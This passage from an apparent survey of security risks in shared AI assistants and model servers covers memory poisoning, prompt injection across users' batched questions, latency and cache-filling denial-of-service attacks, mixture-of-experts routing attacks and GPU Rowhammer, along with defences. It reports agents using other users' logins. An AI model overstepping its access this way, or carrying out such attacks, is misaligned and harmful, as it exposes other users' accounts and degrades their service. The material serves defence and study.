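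*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 such local conventions with GPT-4o. Each changed the meaning of a term, how the assistant processed data (by rounding costs, for instance), or the procedure it followed. The study used later tasks that the assistant could do correctly with a clean memory. With the convention in memory, the results were wrong in 60% and 71% of runs on two medical databases and in 57% on a simulated Slack workspace.

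These rates show that the assistant usually fails to notice when a convention conflicts with a later task. An employer can't use them to predict how often the problem will occur, because the researchers wrote each convention to create such a conflict. On one of the medical databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

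A shared store can also give an agent another user's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. When an agent needed an app, the search returned another user's login for that app 84.7% of the time. The agents used it in at most 3 of 60 runs. But when the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and worded it as the user's record, seven models used it in 80 to 94% of runs. In 29 runs, the agent passed its task's official test while using the wrong person's account, so a company that checks only whether tasks succeed would miss these cases.

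### Defences

#### Recording who wrote each entry

So and colleagues tested pairs of notes that were identical except that one named the login's owner. With the name, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. The name had to come before the login or inside the sentence, since a tag at the end of the line helped only some models. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the software should take the owner from the signed-in account, never from the text of the conversation.

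Recording the author's name is less useful against the summary buttons. These buttons put the company's words in the user's input box, so a simple record would list the user as the author. The product would also have to record that the text came from a link, and could then ask the user before saving anything.

#### Separating users' stores

If each user has a separate store, one user's notes cannot reach another user through it. When So and colleagues tried 54 ways of writing to and searching a shared store, every one exposed other people's logins, in 29% to nearly 100% of cases. Only separate stores removed the exposure completely.

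The drawback is that people use a shared assistant because they want to share something. Patlan and colleagues tried a compromise in which a small model sorted users by task and the assistant saw only the history of the current task. No attack crossed from one task to another. Honest users' success rate fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in the Slack workspace, partly because of sorting errors. It changed by only about 3 points in the other two settings. The method doesn't protect users from an attacker working on the same task.

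*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that, in whatever remains shared, saving an entry must never widen the group it applies to without notice. The analyst's definition of "last year" would then apply only to the analyst until someone decided that it should apply to the whole hospital. However, separation does not protect a user from a note that an outsider has planted in that user's private store.

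#### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A product can clean a conversation before storing it. Yang, Li and colleagues had a language model remove personal conventions and keep the reusable content, or store nothing if it could not separate the two. Contamination in the Slack workspace fell from 57% to 6%. On the medical databases it fell only to 33% and 41%, because the assistant also stored the program code from earlier answers. The cleaning removed the sentence about "last year" but left the code that applied it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that saved procedures are also a weak point under attack, more vulnerable than ordinary memories or conversation history.

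Pulipaka and colleagues tried to defend against outsiders by warning the model not to follow instructions in a document to save memories. The table gives the percentage of false preferences and beliefs that each model still saved. In the last two columns, the attacker tuned the attack against this defence.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Refined warning | Refined warning, tuned attack | Simple warning and marked documents, tuned attack |
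|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 56.4 |

The warning refined by an automatic search looks almost perfect until the attacker adapts to it. Labelling outside documents as untrusted works well for Kimi but badly for DeepSeek. A company therefore has to test these defences on its own model, against someone who knows how they work. The warnings interfered little with normal use, since the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

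Checking stored text again when the assistant retrieves it can catch attacks that the first check missed, but current filters still miss most attacks. Xie and colleagues tested four widely used filters, which flagged between 0 and 14.8% of attacks when the text first arrived and between 0.4 and 36.2% when the assistant retrieved it. One likely reason is that these filters look for text that resembles a command, and a false fact in a list of notes does not.

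#### Letting users inspect their memory

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is worth doing, but users have to know that the list exists and notice a false entry among true ones, and a false preference for a brand of software looks just like a real one.

Deleting the entry may also not be enough, because an agent that acts on a planted note can save a record that repeats the instruction. When planted text resurfaced in *MemoryDojo*, these later copies were involved 18% to 40% of the time if the text was untuned, and 37% to 63% of the time if it was tuned. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with agents that learn new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful procedures restored little of the lost performance, while also removing everything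 derived from them restored more, but not all of it. For a delete button to work properly, the product has to track which notes it made from which others.

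## Slowing or stopping a model service that many users share

A product can keep each user's notes separate and still run everyone's requests on the same machines, so an attacker who overloads those machines can make other users wait. Sending requests that take a lot of computation often isn't enough to cause delays, because modern servers are good at keeping one slow request from holding up the others. That protection fails when a resource that all the requests need, usually memory, runs out.

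### How a server handles a request

A language model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the KV cache has to cover the prompt and the answer so far. Longer texts need more cache memory, and *CachePrune* (2026) explains that this limits how many users a server can handle at once.

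*Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) simulates a server running a model with 8 billion weights. Its cache has 12,000 blocks of 16 tokens, so it holds 192,000 tokens. At 131 kilobytes per token, that takes about 25 gigabytes. The cache can hold 192 conversations of 1,000 tokens or 24 of 8,000.

In each step, a serving program selects a batch of requests, runs the model once and releases the results. By default, these programs admit waiting requests in order of arrival, according to *Where the Savings Go* (2026). Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, or therefore how much memory the request will need, so vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, allocates cache blocks as the text grows. If the blocks run out, it evicts a running request. According to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced vLLM, the server can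 either copy the request's cache to the computer's ordinary memory and bring it back later, or delete the cache and recompute it.

Users notice a busy server mainly through the *time to first token*, the wait from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the answer. This wait can become very long without any attacker. In the simulation, each customer's median wait was less than a tenth of a second at 3 requests per second. At 4 per second, the server looked healthy for five minutes, but follow-up requests from automated agents piled up, and over half an hour the median wait passed 40 seconds. On a server this busy, an attacker has to add only a little traffic.

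### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of attacking a model with sponge examples, which are inputs built to make it use as much time or energy as possible. The attack works because two texts of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. Models split unfamiliar words into more tokens, so a single typing mistake in "Athazagoraphobia" raises its token count from 4 to 7. A translation model also keeps generating until it produces an end marker, and some inputs delay that marker for a long time.

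The researchers found such inputs by measuring how much energy many candidates used, combining the ones that used the most, and repeating the process. Energy use rose by only 11% on one classification task with very short inputs, but by a factor of 26 to 31 in three of four translation tests. Image models were much less affected.

The researchers also tried the attack on Microsoft's Azure translator, where inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. This is the best-known result, but they deliberately sent one request at a time, so they measured only their own wait, not any harm to other users.

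Most later attacks on chatbots are meant to make the answer longer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of them. One, Engorgio, made open models write answers 2 to 13 times as long as normal. Another, OverThink, plants puzzles in public web pages. A model that reads such a page uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still answers correctly, so the person who asked waits longer without knowing why.

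When an attack makes the model write until it reaches its length limit, the reported multiple depends mostly on that limit. If answers normally take 400 tokens and the server allows 8,000, the attack can make an answer at most 20 times as long. Gu and colleagues point out that a request that takes a lot of computation harms the service only if the server lacks spare capacity or the delay spreads through a resource that users share.

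### Why a long answer usually delays only its author

On older servers, one long answer could delay a whole batch, because the server started the next batch only when every request in the current one had finished. With *continuous batching*, the server updates the batch after every step, so a waiting request replaces a finished one even if another answer in the batch has thousands of tokens to go.

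In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and attacked it with LoopLLM, a method that makes models repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Even when 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. The time between tokens in their answers also rose by about 7%, because the processor has to read the cached text of every running request at each step.

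The paper derives a limit on the extra wait that one hostile request can cause on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wait with attack}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{wait without}] \le \frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

$T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server needs to process the attacker's prompt, and $B$ is the number of requests in a batch. If processing the prompt takes 100 milliseconds and the batch has 16 requests, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The limit does not depend on the length of the attacker's answer, but the formula holds only while the server has free places in the batch and spare memory.

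Two older attacks caused long delays in the paper's main tests, although its summary calls the older attacks "largely ineffective" against modern servers. LoopLLM raised the average time to first token on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds, and ExtendAttack raised it on Google's Gemma3-12B from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds. In both cases the server evicted requests more than a thousand times, a sign that its memory had run out.

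### What happens when the cache is full

A full cache can block the queue. Suppose 11,900 of the server's 12,000 blocks are in use. The next request has a prompt of 2,400 tokens and needs 150 blocks, but only 100 are free. Behind it are ten short questions that need 5 blocks each. All ten would fit, but vLLM stops at the first request that doesn't, to keep the queue in order. All eleven requests wait until running requests release 50 more blocks, which can take a while if an attacker's long answers occupy most of the memory.

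Requests that are already running can also slow down, because their answers keep growing and need new memory blocks. When none are left, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Current versions delete that request's cache and later recompute all of it. A few extra tokens from the attacker can therefore make the server recompute thousands of tokens for another user. If memory is still short when the evicted request resumes, the server may soon evict a request again.

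Wang and colleagues combined both effects in an attack they call Fill and Squeeze. Long answers first fill the cache, and smaller requests then keep it close to full. The attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how full the cache is from the speed of their own answers, since tokens arrive more slowly as it fills. The table shows the results for the version that uses ordinary text prompts, averaged over five runs.

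| Model | Average wait for first token, no attack | Average wait under attack | Slowest 1% of requests waited at least | Attacker's token cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 400 s | $0.75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 168 s | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 110 s | $0.95 |

The harm was very uneven across requests. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% accounted for at least a third of the average wait. A version of the attack that only filled the cache caused about three times as many evictions as the full attack, but the average wait was 3.6 seconds instead of 12.1. This fits the paper's explanation that the blocked queue causes most of the delay.

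The paper gives two ranges for the slowdown. Its abstract reports 75 to 742 times the normal wait, although the results for the DeepSeek model show only 68 times. Its introduction reports 20 to 280 times and compares the attack with older ones, but the main results don't support this as a general range. The text-only version made users wait about 6 times as long as the strongest older attack did on Qwen, and about 9 times as long on Gemma. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone did more damage.

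These results come from a single Nvidia L40S processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, running vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings. All customers shared one cache without individual limits. The attacker could see exactly when each token arrived and had practised on the same model and hardware. An attack of the same strength failed when the model was spread over eight processors.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial service. With an industry partner, the researchers observed a service running a much larger production model, but did not attack it. They classified its memory use correctly 77% of the time on one server and 68% when a gateway alternated between two.

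The attack also works on SGLang, a serving program like vLLM, where it raised the average wait to 42 seconds with Qwen and 212 seconds with Gemma. LoopLLM raised the wait with Gemma even further, to 267 seconds. SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so it can stop admitting requests while much of its memory is still empty.

### Delays outside the model server

#### Errors that close routes for other customers

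Organisations that use several model servers often put a *gateway* in front of them to check each customer's quota and choose a server. If a server returns errors, the gateway stops using it for a few seconds, a pause known as a *cooldown*. Applying the cooldown to every customer usually makes sense, because a crashed server is down for all of them.

An error that involves only one customer can still affect the others. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that the University of Minnesota uses. In one test, each customer could send 15 requests per minute, but the two main servers together accepted only 12. The attacker sent 14, which was within the quota, and the servers began to refuse requests. The gateway then stopped sending anyone's requests to those servers, and another customer's next request went to a backup in a different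 region.

An attacker can also cause a cooldown with requests that never reach a server. When a customer exceeds their quota, LiteLLM itself rejects the request, but it could record the rejection as a server failure. Two rejected requests were enough to send another customer to the backup. The attacker needs to know the servers' internal identifiers, and the researchers did not measure how hard those are to find.

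A cooldown can last longer than the problem that caused it. In a 90-second test, an attacker who was active about 1.5% of the time got 148 of another customer's 219 requests refused. Most of the experiments used simulated model servers, and this test had no customer quotas, so the exact figures may differ on a real service.

These attacks can do more than make users wait. A customer whose data must stay in one region has to choose between breaking that rule and getting no answer. An attack on availability can also compromise the integrity of results. In another experiment, five voters decided multiple-choice questions by majority, and the attacker controlled one of them. The attacker closed the other four voters' routes, which changed all eight decisions that had previously gone against the attacker.

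#### Help that arrives too late

Delays can also lower accuracy. Some cars and cameras run a small model on the device and send selected images to a larger model in the cloud. They use the cloud's answer if it arrives in time and otherwise rely on the small model.

In *Denial of Deadline*, Tavori, Sela and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a shared model service in a cloud that starts more servers when traffic rises. The new servers need time to warm up, so the attacker sends a burst of valid requests, waits until the cloud has shut the extra servers down, and then sends another burst. About 4,000 requests raised the response time for the slowest 1% of other users' requests from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds, well past the 250-millisecond deadline.

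The researchers then applied these delays to a system that tracks objects in real driving videos. Tracking quality fell by 7.0 points on a standard score, almost to the level of the small model alone. The loss ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 points depending on which part of the video the attack hit. Accuracy fell by nearly half for trucks and substantially for bicycles and stop signs. The system kept returning results throughout, so checks of its uptime and response time would have found nothing wrong.

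An attacker may not need to send extra traffic to slow a shared service. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that slightly alters images to lower the small model's confidence, so that more of them are sent to the cloud. The share sent rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. In the main simulation, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took 10.46 times as long, and under other traffic patterns they took 2.26 to 12.8 times as long.

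Other shared parts can fail in similar ways. The same survey describes a single planted document that kept a shared safety filter so busy that other agents had to wait for it. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a test tool that looks for bugs that let a valid request severely delay others.

### What the attacker pays

| Method | What the attacker sent | Effect on others | Where it was tested |
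|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, cache not full | 50–75% of all requests | 3–5.7% longer wait for first token | One processor |
| Long answers that fill the cache | 180–321 requests, $0.67–0.95 | Average wait of 5–98 seconds | One processor, default settings |
| Errors that close shared routes | As few as two rejected requests | Backup server or no service | Test gateway, mostly simulated servers |
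| Bursts that delay cloud help | About 4,000 requests | Tracking quality down 7.0 points | Simulation with real driving videos |

Filling a cache is cheap because customers usually pay for tokens, not for the time those tokens spend in memory. At Wang and colleagues' example price of $1.50 per million output tokens, generating enough text to fill the 192,000-token cache once costs about 29 cents. The attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, when honest users had already filled part of the memory.

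These figures leave out the hardware on which the attacker practises and any extra accounts, so the true cost is higher. A larger service also has more memory to fill, and its attacker can't easily choose which customers share a server with them. The attack therefore seems more useful against a small provider than against one particular customer of a large one.

A provider could charge for memory as well. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* measures how long each request holds each block and divides the cost accordingly. This makes bills fairer and would make holding memory for a long time more expensive. But even at ten times the price, the attacks in the table would cost less than $10 per run, which wouldn't deter anyone with a serious motive.

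### Defences

Wang and colleagues discuss several changes to the server but did not test most of them against their attack. The argument for quotas, fair queuing and skip-ahead admission is therefore based mainly on how the attack works.

#### Quotas for each customer

A limit on requests per minute does little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred long answers and can spread them over several accounts. A limit on cache memory is more direct. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) reports that vLLM's memory system has no such limits between customers, and proposes separate limits for the whole server, each department and each session.

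Strict quotas waste memory. If 20 customers split the 192,000-token cache equally, each gets 9,600 tokens, and none of them can process a 15,000-token contract even when the server is otherwise idle. If each account can instead use up to a quarter of the cache, the contract fits and no single account can fill the server, but four accounts together can. The quota should therefore apply to each payer's accounts combined. As with false feedback, this protection depends on how well the provider can tell that several accounts belong to one person.

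#### Fair queuing

A server can track how much service each customer has received and give the next free place to whoever has received least, rather than serving customers in order of arrival. An attacker who has already used 50,000 tokens then waits behind a customer who has used 300. The Virtual Token Counter does this by counting tokens. *Equinox* (2025) argues that the same number of tokens can put very different loads on a server, and proposes separate counters for the service customers get and the resources they use.

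Fair queuing would prevent most of the blocking at the front of the queue. It doesn't take memory away from requests that are already running, so everyone's answers may still arrive slowly. A rule that is too strict also hurts honest customers with long documents.

#### Skip-ahead admission

The server could also pass over a request that doesn't fit and admit smaller ones behind it. In the earlier example, all ten short questions would start at once. The person with the 2,400-token prompt might then wait much longer, because new short requests keep taking the free blocks. An attacker could send short requests to cause this delay. Limiting how long others may skip ahead of a request would help, but once that time runs out, the queue can block again.

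Changing which request the server evicts involves a similar trade-off. If the server evicts the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one, it will likely remove the attacker's long answers first, but also honest users' long conversations, which take the most computation to redo.

#### Length caps

With a limit of 8,000 tokens per conversation, 24 conversations can fill the example server, and lowering the limit to 1,000 raises that number to 192. Length caps also have some experimental support. When Wang and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, other users waited no longer than usual. The cap may not be the only reason, because this model also tends to end its answers early.

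The cap has to limit the computation the server does. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on what enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on what comes out. If an app shows only the first 500 tokens but the server generates 8,000, the cap saves no computation. A short limit makes the product useless for long reports and large programs. Providers can reduce this problem by allowing longer outputs only for customers they know, or only when the server has memory to spare.

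Filters that look for strange prompts are a poor substitute. They can catch the garbled text that some older attacks use, but Fill and Squeeze also works with ordinary requests for long answers.

#### Separate error records

For gateways, Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. The first marks rejections caused by a customer's own quota, so that they can't count as server failures. The second keeps a separate record for each customer when a server reports too many requests, while crashes still close the server to everyone. After the servers had recovered, the second repair reduced the number of other customers' requests sent to the backup from 54 of 60 to none in five paired runs, while the attacker still had to wait. Shortening the cooldown also restored service, but it let the attacker back in.

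With separate records, each customer has to discover an overloaded server individually. With 64 customers, the number of requests sent to such servers rose from 15 to 209. After a simulated crash with four customers, the repaired gateway answered only 13 of the first 40 requests, compared with 35 for the original. This side effect is unexplained. A gateway could avoid many of the extra attempts if it knew which customers share a provider quota, but the error message doesn't contain that information.

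## Changing other users' answers through shared computation

Sharing a machine can also make other users' answers wrong, which is harder to notice than a delay. On a properly isolated server, an answer depends only on the user's own request and on whatever the operator has deliberately chosen to share. If $x$ is a request and $X$ is the batch that contains it, the model $f$ should give

$$f(x \mid X) = f(x \mid \{x\}) \quad \text{for every batch } X$$

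Most of the computation in a language model keeps the requests in a batch separate, so a request should get the same answer whatever else is in the batch. Small differences can still appear, because the processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes, and the rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. A difference larger than rounding would explain suggests that one request has influenced another. The cause can be the model's design, the way an application writes its prompts, a bug in the serving program or a fault in the memory chips.

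### Experts with limited room

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights work on any one token. The layer's output for a token $z$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

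where $e_i(z)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(z)$ is the importance the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it didn't choose.

Hardware runs most efficiently when the experts have similar amounts of work. Some implementations therefore limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch:

$$B_e = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts per token, $B$ is the number of requests in the batch, $T$ is the number of tokens in each request, $n$ is the number of experts, and $C$ is the factor that raises each expert's limit above an even split. With 8 requests of 12 tokens, an even split in Mixtral would give each expert 24 tokens, and $C = 1.6$ raises the limit to 38. A common routing method assigns tokens to experts in the order their requests appear in the batch. Once an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to a different one,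 so one user's text can change how the model processes another's.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this to make Mixtral get 1 + 1 wrong. The victim's request was last in a batch of eight, and the attacker wrote the other seven. At first the model's most likely answer was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, followed by "1" with about 20%. They changed the attacker's tokens at random and kept the changes that made "2" less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and pushed out the victim's only token there, and "1" had become the most likely answer.

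The attacker in this experiment had unusual advantages. They controlled seven of the eight requests and the order of the batch, could target the same victim repeatedly, and saw the model's word probabilities. The model was also nearly undecided before the attack. The attacker's text, reused against two similar sums, changed one of the answers. The attack failed when the victim's request came first or when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens.

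Mixtral's default version has no limit, so the researchers had to add one for the attack to work. They wrote in 2024 that many mixture-of-experts models were trained and deployed with limits, but called their work a proof of concept in a "toy" setting. Outsiders usually can't tell how a commercial model routes its tokens, so it is unclear how many current products have this weakness.

Removing the limit stops the attack completely but uses more memory and computation. Shuffling the batch, allowing more slack and choosing experts partly at random also stopped the attack in the researchers' tests, but a better search might get around these defenses.

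The same competition for space can reveal what another user wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) guessed a victim's text one token at a time. They identified a correct guess by checking whether it competed with the real token for an expert's last place. They recovered 996 of 1,000 messages, each a common English word. The test used two layers of Mixtral with a different routing method, and the attacker had a copy of the model and controlled the batch.

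### Several users' questions in one prompt

Some applications save money by putting several users' questions into a single prompt. If five people ask about the same long document, the model has to read it only once. The model reads all five questions as one text, whereas a server keeps the requests in a batch separate. An instruction in one question can therefore affect the answers to the others, even if the server works correctly.

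Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built 8,000 such prompts from maths and reading questions and tested them mostly on models from 2024. One question in each prompt contained an instruction to alter every answer, such as by adding a link or changing the final number. Instructions to alter the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths questions from 92% to 24.6%. Increasing the number of questions per prompt from five to ten made little difference.

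The researchers then added a warning to treat every question separately. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the attacker's instruction.

| Model | No defence | Warning | Warning, and attacker tries to override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
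| DeepSeek-R1 (small sample) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

The warning worked well for only one model. A second defence, tested on two small models, used a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags prompts that seem to contain an attack. It was correct about 92 to 93% of the time on instructions it hadn't seen in training. A false alarm does little harm, because the application can send the questions in a flagged prompt one at a time.

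Yue and Yao wrote the prompts themselves, so their results don't show how many products combine strangers' questions or how newer models would respond. A product can prevent the problem by never combining different users' questions. It can still avoid most of the repeated work if the server processes the document once, stores the intermediate results, and reuses them for five separate requests. The server must keep track of what it has stored for this to work.

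### Faults in how a server handles its cache

Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks of a server's KV cache, and when a request ends, other requests can reuse its blocks. If the server's record of a block's contents is wrong, the model may continue one user's answer using intermediate results computed from another user's text.

In May 2026, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* showed that such faults were easy to find in vLLM and SGLang. Its test tool, GRIEF, is a *fuzzer*, a program that keeps changing the input to other software until that software misbehaves. While most fuzzers change one input at a time, GRIEF changes a timed script for several clients. The script specifies when each request starts, how long its prompt is and whether the client cancels or disconnects.

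GRIEF can shift the timing, add or remove events, or join parts of two scripts, such as one that fills the cache and one that then puts it under pressure. It keeps the scripts that cause unusual behaviour and develops them further. It can also send the same prompt in different scripts, so that a difference in the answers suggests a cause in the server rather than in the prompt. After each run, it looks for long waits, damaged answers and memory that the server failed to release, and it replays suspicious scripts to rule out chance.

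The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each program. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the programs' developers confirmed 10. Two have received CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The paper's breakdown by type lists only 13. Seven corrupted stored state or broke the isolation between requests, and the developers confirmed all seven. They also confirmed two of the four severe slowdowns and one of the two crashes.

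#### Wrong answers that look normal

The researchers tested one of the cache faults on school maths problems with Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, ten times each. In one problem, a mother has 24 baby outfits, receives twice as many at a party and then gets 15 more. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in every trial. The wrong answers were still fluent and in the usual format, and the server reported no error.

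The damage was less clear in another problem, where the model reached the correct answer, 20, but then kept rechecking its work until the output was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, though the model never gave 40 as its answer. The user would still have received a confusing reply.

The attacker could damage an answer but couldn't choose its content, so the fault seems more useful for sabotage than for inserting a particular false statement. When the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the victim's wrong answer stayed exactly the same. The paper describes one symptom as a wrong value "copied from another request", but this result makes copying doubtful as a general explanation.

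#### A slowdown that fair queuing cannot fix

Another bug let a single client almost stop a vLLM server. The attacker sent valid requests one at a time for 47 minutes. During the attack, only 16 requests from eight other clients received a first token, compared with 3,618 in the period before it. Their median time to first token rose from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, a factor of about 1,550, although the paper reports a factor of 1,361. Both figures understate the harm because they leave out the requests that never got an answer.

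The attacker's request caused this by creating extra work for the CPU that runs vLLM's main loop, rather than through the full memory and blocked queues described earlier. The operating system kept pausing the loop, and the GPU sat idle during each pause. Fair queuing can't help during these pauses because the code that would apply it isn't running.

#### A crash caused by valid requests

GRIEF took about two minutes to find a way to crash SGLang while it was serving several *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model for different customers. SGLang could handle each request on its own, but a certain combination made its list of active adapters differ from the adapters it had loaded, and the server shut down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the requests logged just before it had mostly succeeded. An operator who looked only at the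 last few requests would probably blame the wrong customer.

The researchers tested only their own servers, with small models on a fast processor. The results therefore can't show how often commercial services mix up requests. But they found serious faults in two widely used programs in only eight hours of testing, so there are probably more.

### Flipped bits in graphics memory

An attacker can also change answers by damaging the model's weights while they are in memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Researchers call this *Rowhammer* and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

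Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, but flipping one bit can ruin a model if it is in the right place. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the number's size. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by $2^{16}$, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Later layers then receive values far outside the range they were trained on.

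The researchers attacked five image-recognition models, making 50 attempts on each and targeting a different weight each time. In the worst case for ResNet50, a single flipped bit reduced accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing among 1,000 categories would give. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Two of the four flips the researchers tried had almost no effect, because those flips changed the least important part of the weight's value.

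This attacker needs much more access than someone who sends prompts to a chatbot. They must run their own program on the same graphics card as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. They must also get the victim's weights placed next to memory they control, and the card's error correction must be off.

#### Attacks since 2026

The flips became more dangerous when attackers aimed them at *page tables*, which determine what memory a program can access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that two teams used flipped bits to take control of the host computer's main memory. Their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. This hardware restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

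In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host even with the IOMMU on. They could also read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' secret keys and a language model's weights. By altering a single instruction in one of Nvidia's maths libraries, they cut the accuracy of image models to as low as zero. Checking the weights would not have detected this, because they were unchanged.

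Until then, error correction had stopped all of these attacks. On the affected cards, it adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes, which lets the card repair one flipped bit and detect two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, about 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes.

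They then turned on error correction for an A6000 and attacked four sections of its memory. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired incorrectly without detecting the mistake. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. At about one error an hour, and with typical cloud repair times, the card would be unavailable for almost a quarter of the day.

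The undetected error also let them take full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, detected errors were enough, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after an error before it stopped. Finding usable bits took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

| Attack | What it achieved | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Image models' accuracy near zero | Yes |
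| GDDRHammer, GeForge | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | Control of the card and the host | Yes |
| GPUThor | Crashes and control of the host | No |

GPUThor worked only on workstation cards from one generation (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). It flipped no bits on seven other kinds of card, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. GPUHammer had also failed on the A100, a server card with a different type of memory. The biggest language models usually run on server cards like the A100, so the known attacks threaten small providers and shared workstations more than the leading chatbots. The other cards may still be vulnerable to a better attack, since GPUThor found thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer on the same A6000.

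#### What protects shared cards

Error correction is still worth turning on. It stops the earlier attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. It reduced speed by 3 to 10% in machine-learning tests and available memory by about 6%. But OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passes on Nvidia's advice not to rely on it alone. Nvidia also recommends turning on the IOMMU, using data-centre cards where security matters most, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update can't fully fix the problem.

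Giving each customer a separate card prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's model. Some server cards can instead divide their memory so that customers never share the same section of a chip, which also blocks the attack in *GPUHammer*. Neither measure necessarily protects the host, because GPUBreach and GPUThor can take it over from a card with only one user. Other customers are still at risk if that host also manages their cards or stores their model files.

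### How an operator can test isolation

An operator can check isolation by running the same prompts alone, beside ordinary requests, and beside requests that put the server under pressure, then comparing the answers. The GRIEF maths test used these three conditions. The runs beside ordinary requests show how much answers vary when nobody is attacking. The model should always choose its most likely next token during the test, so that random sampling doesn't hide a fault.

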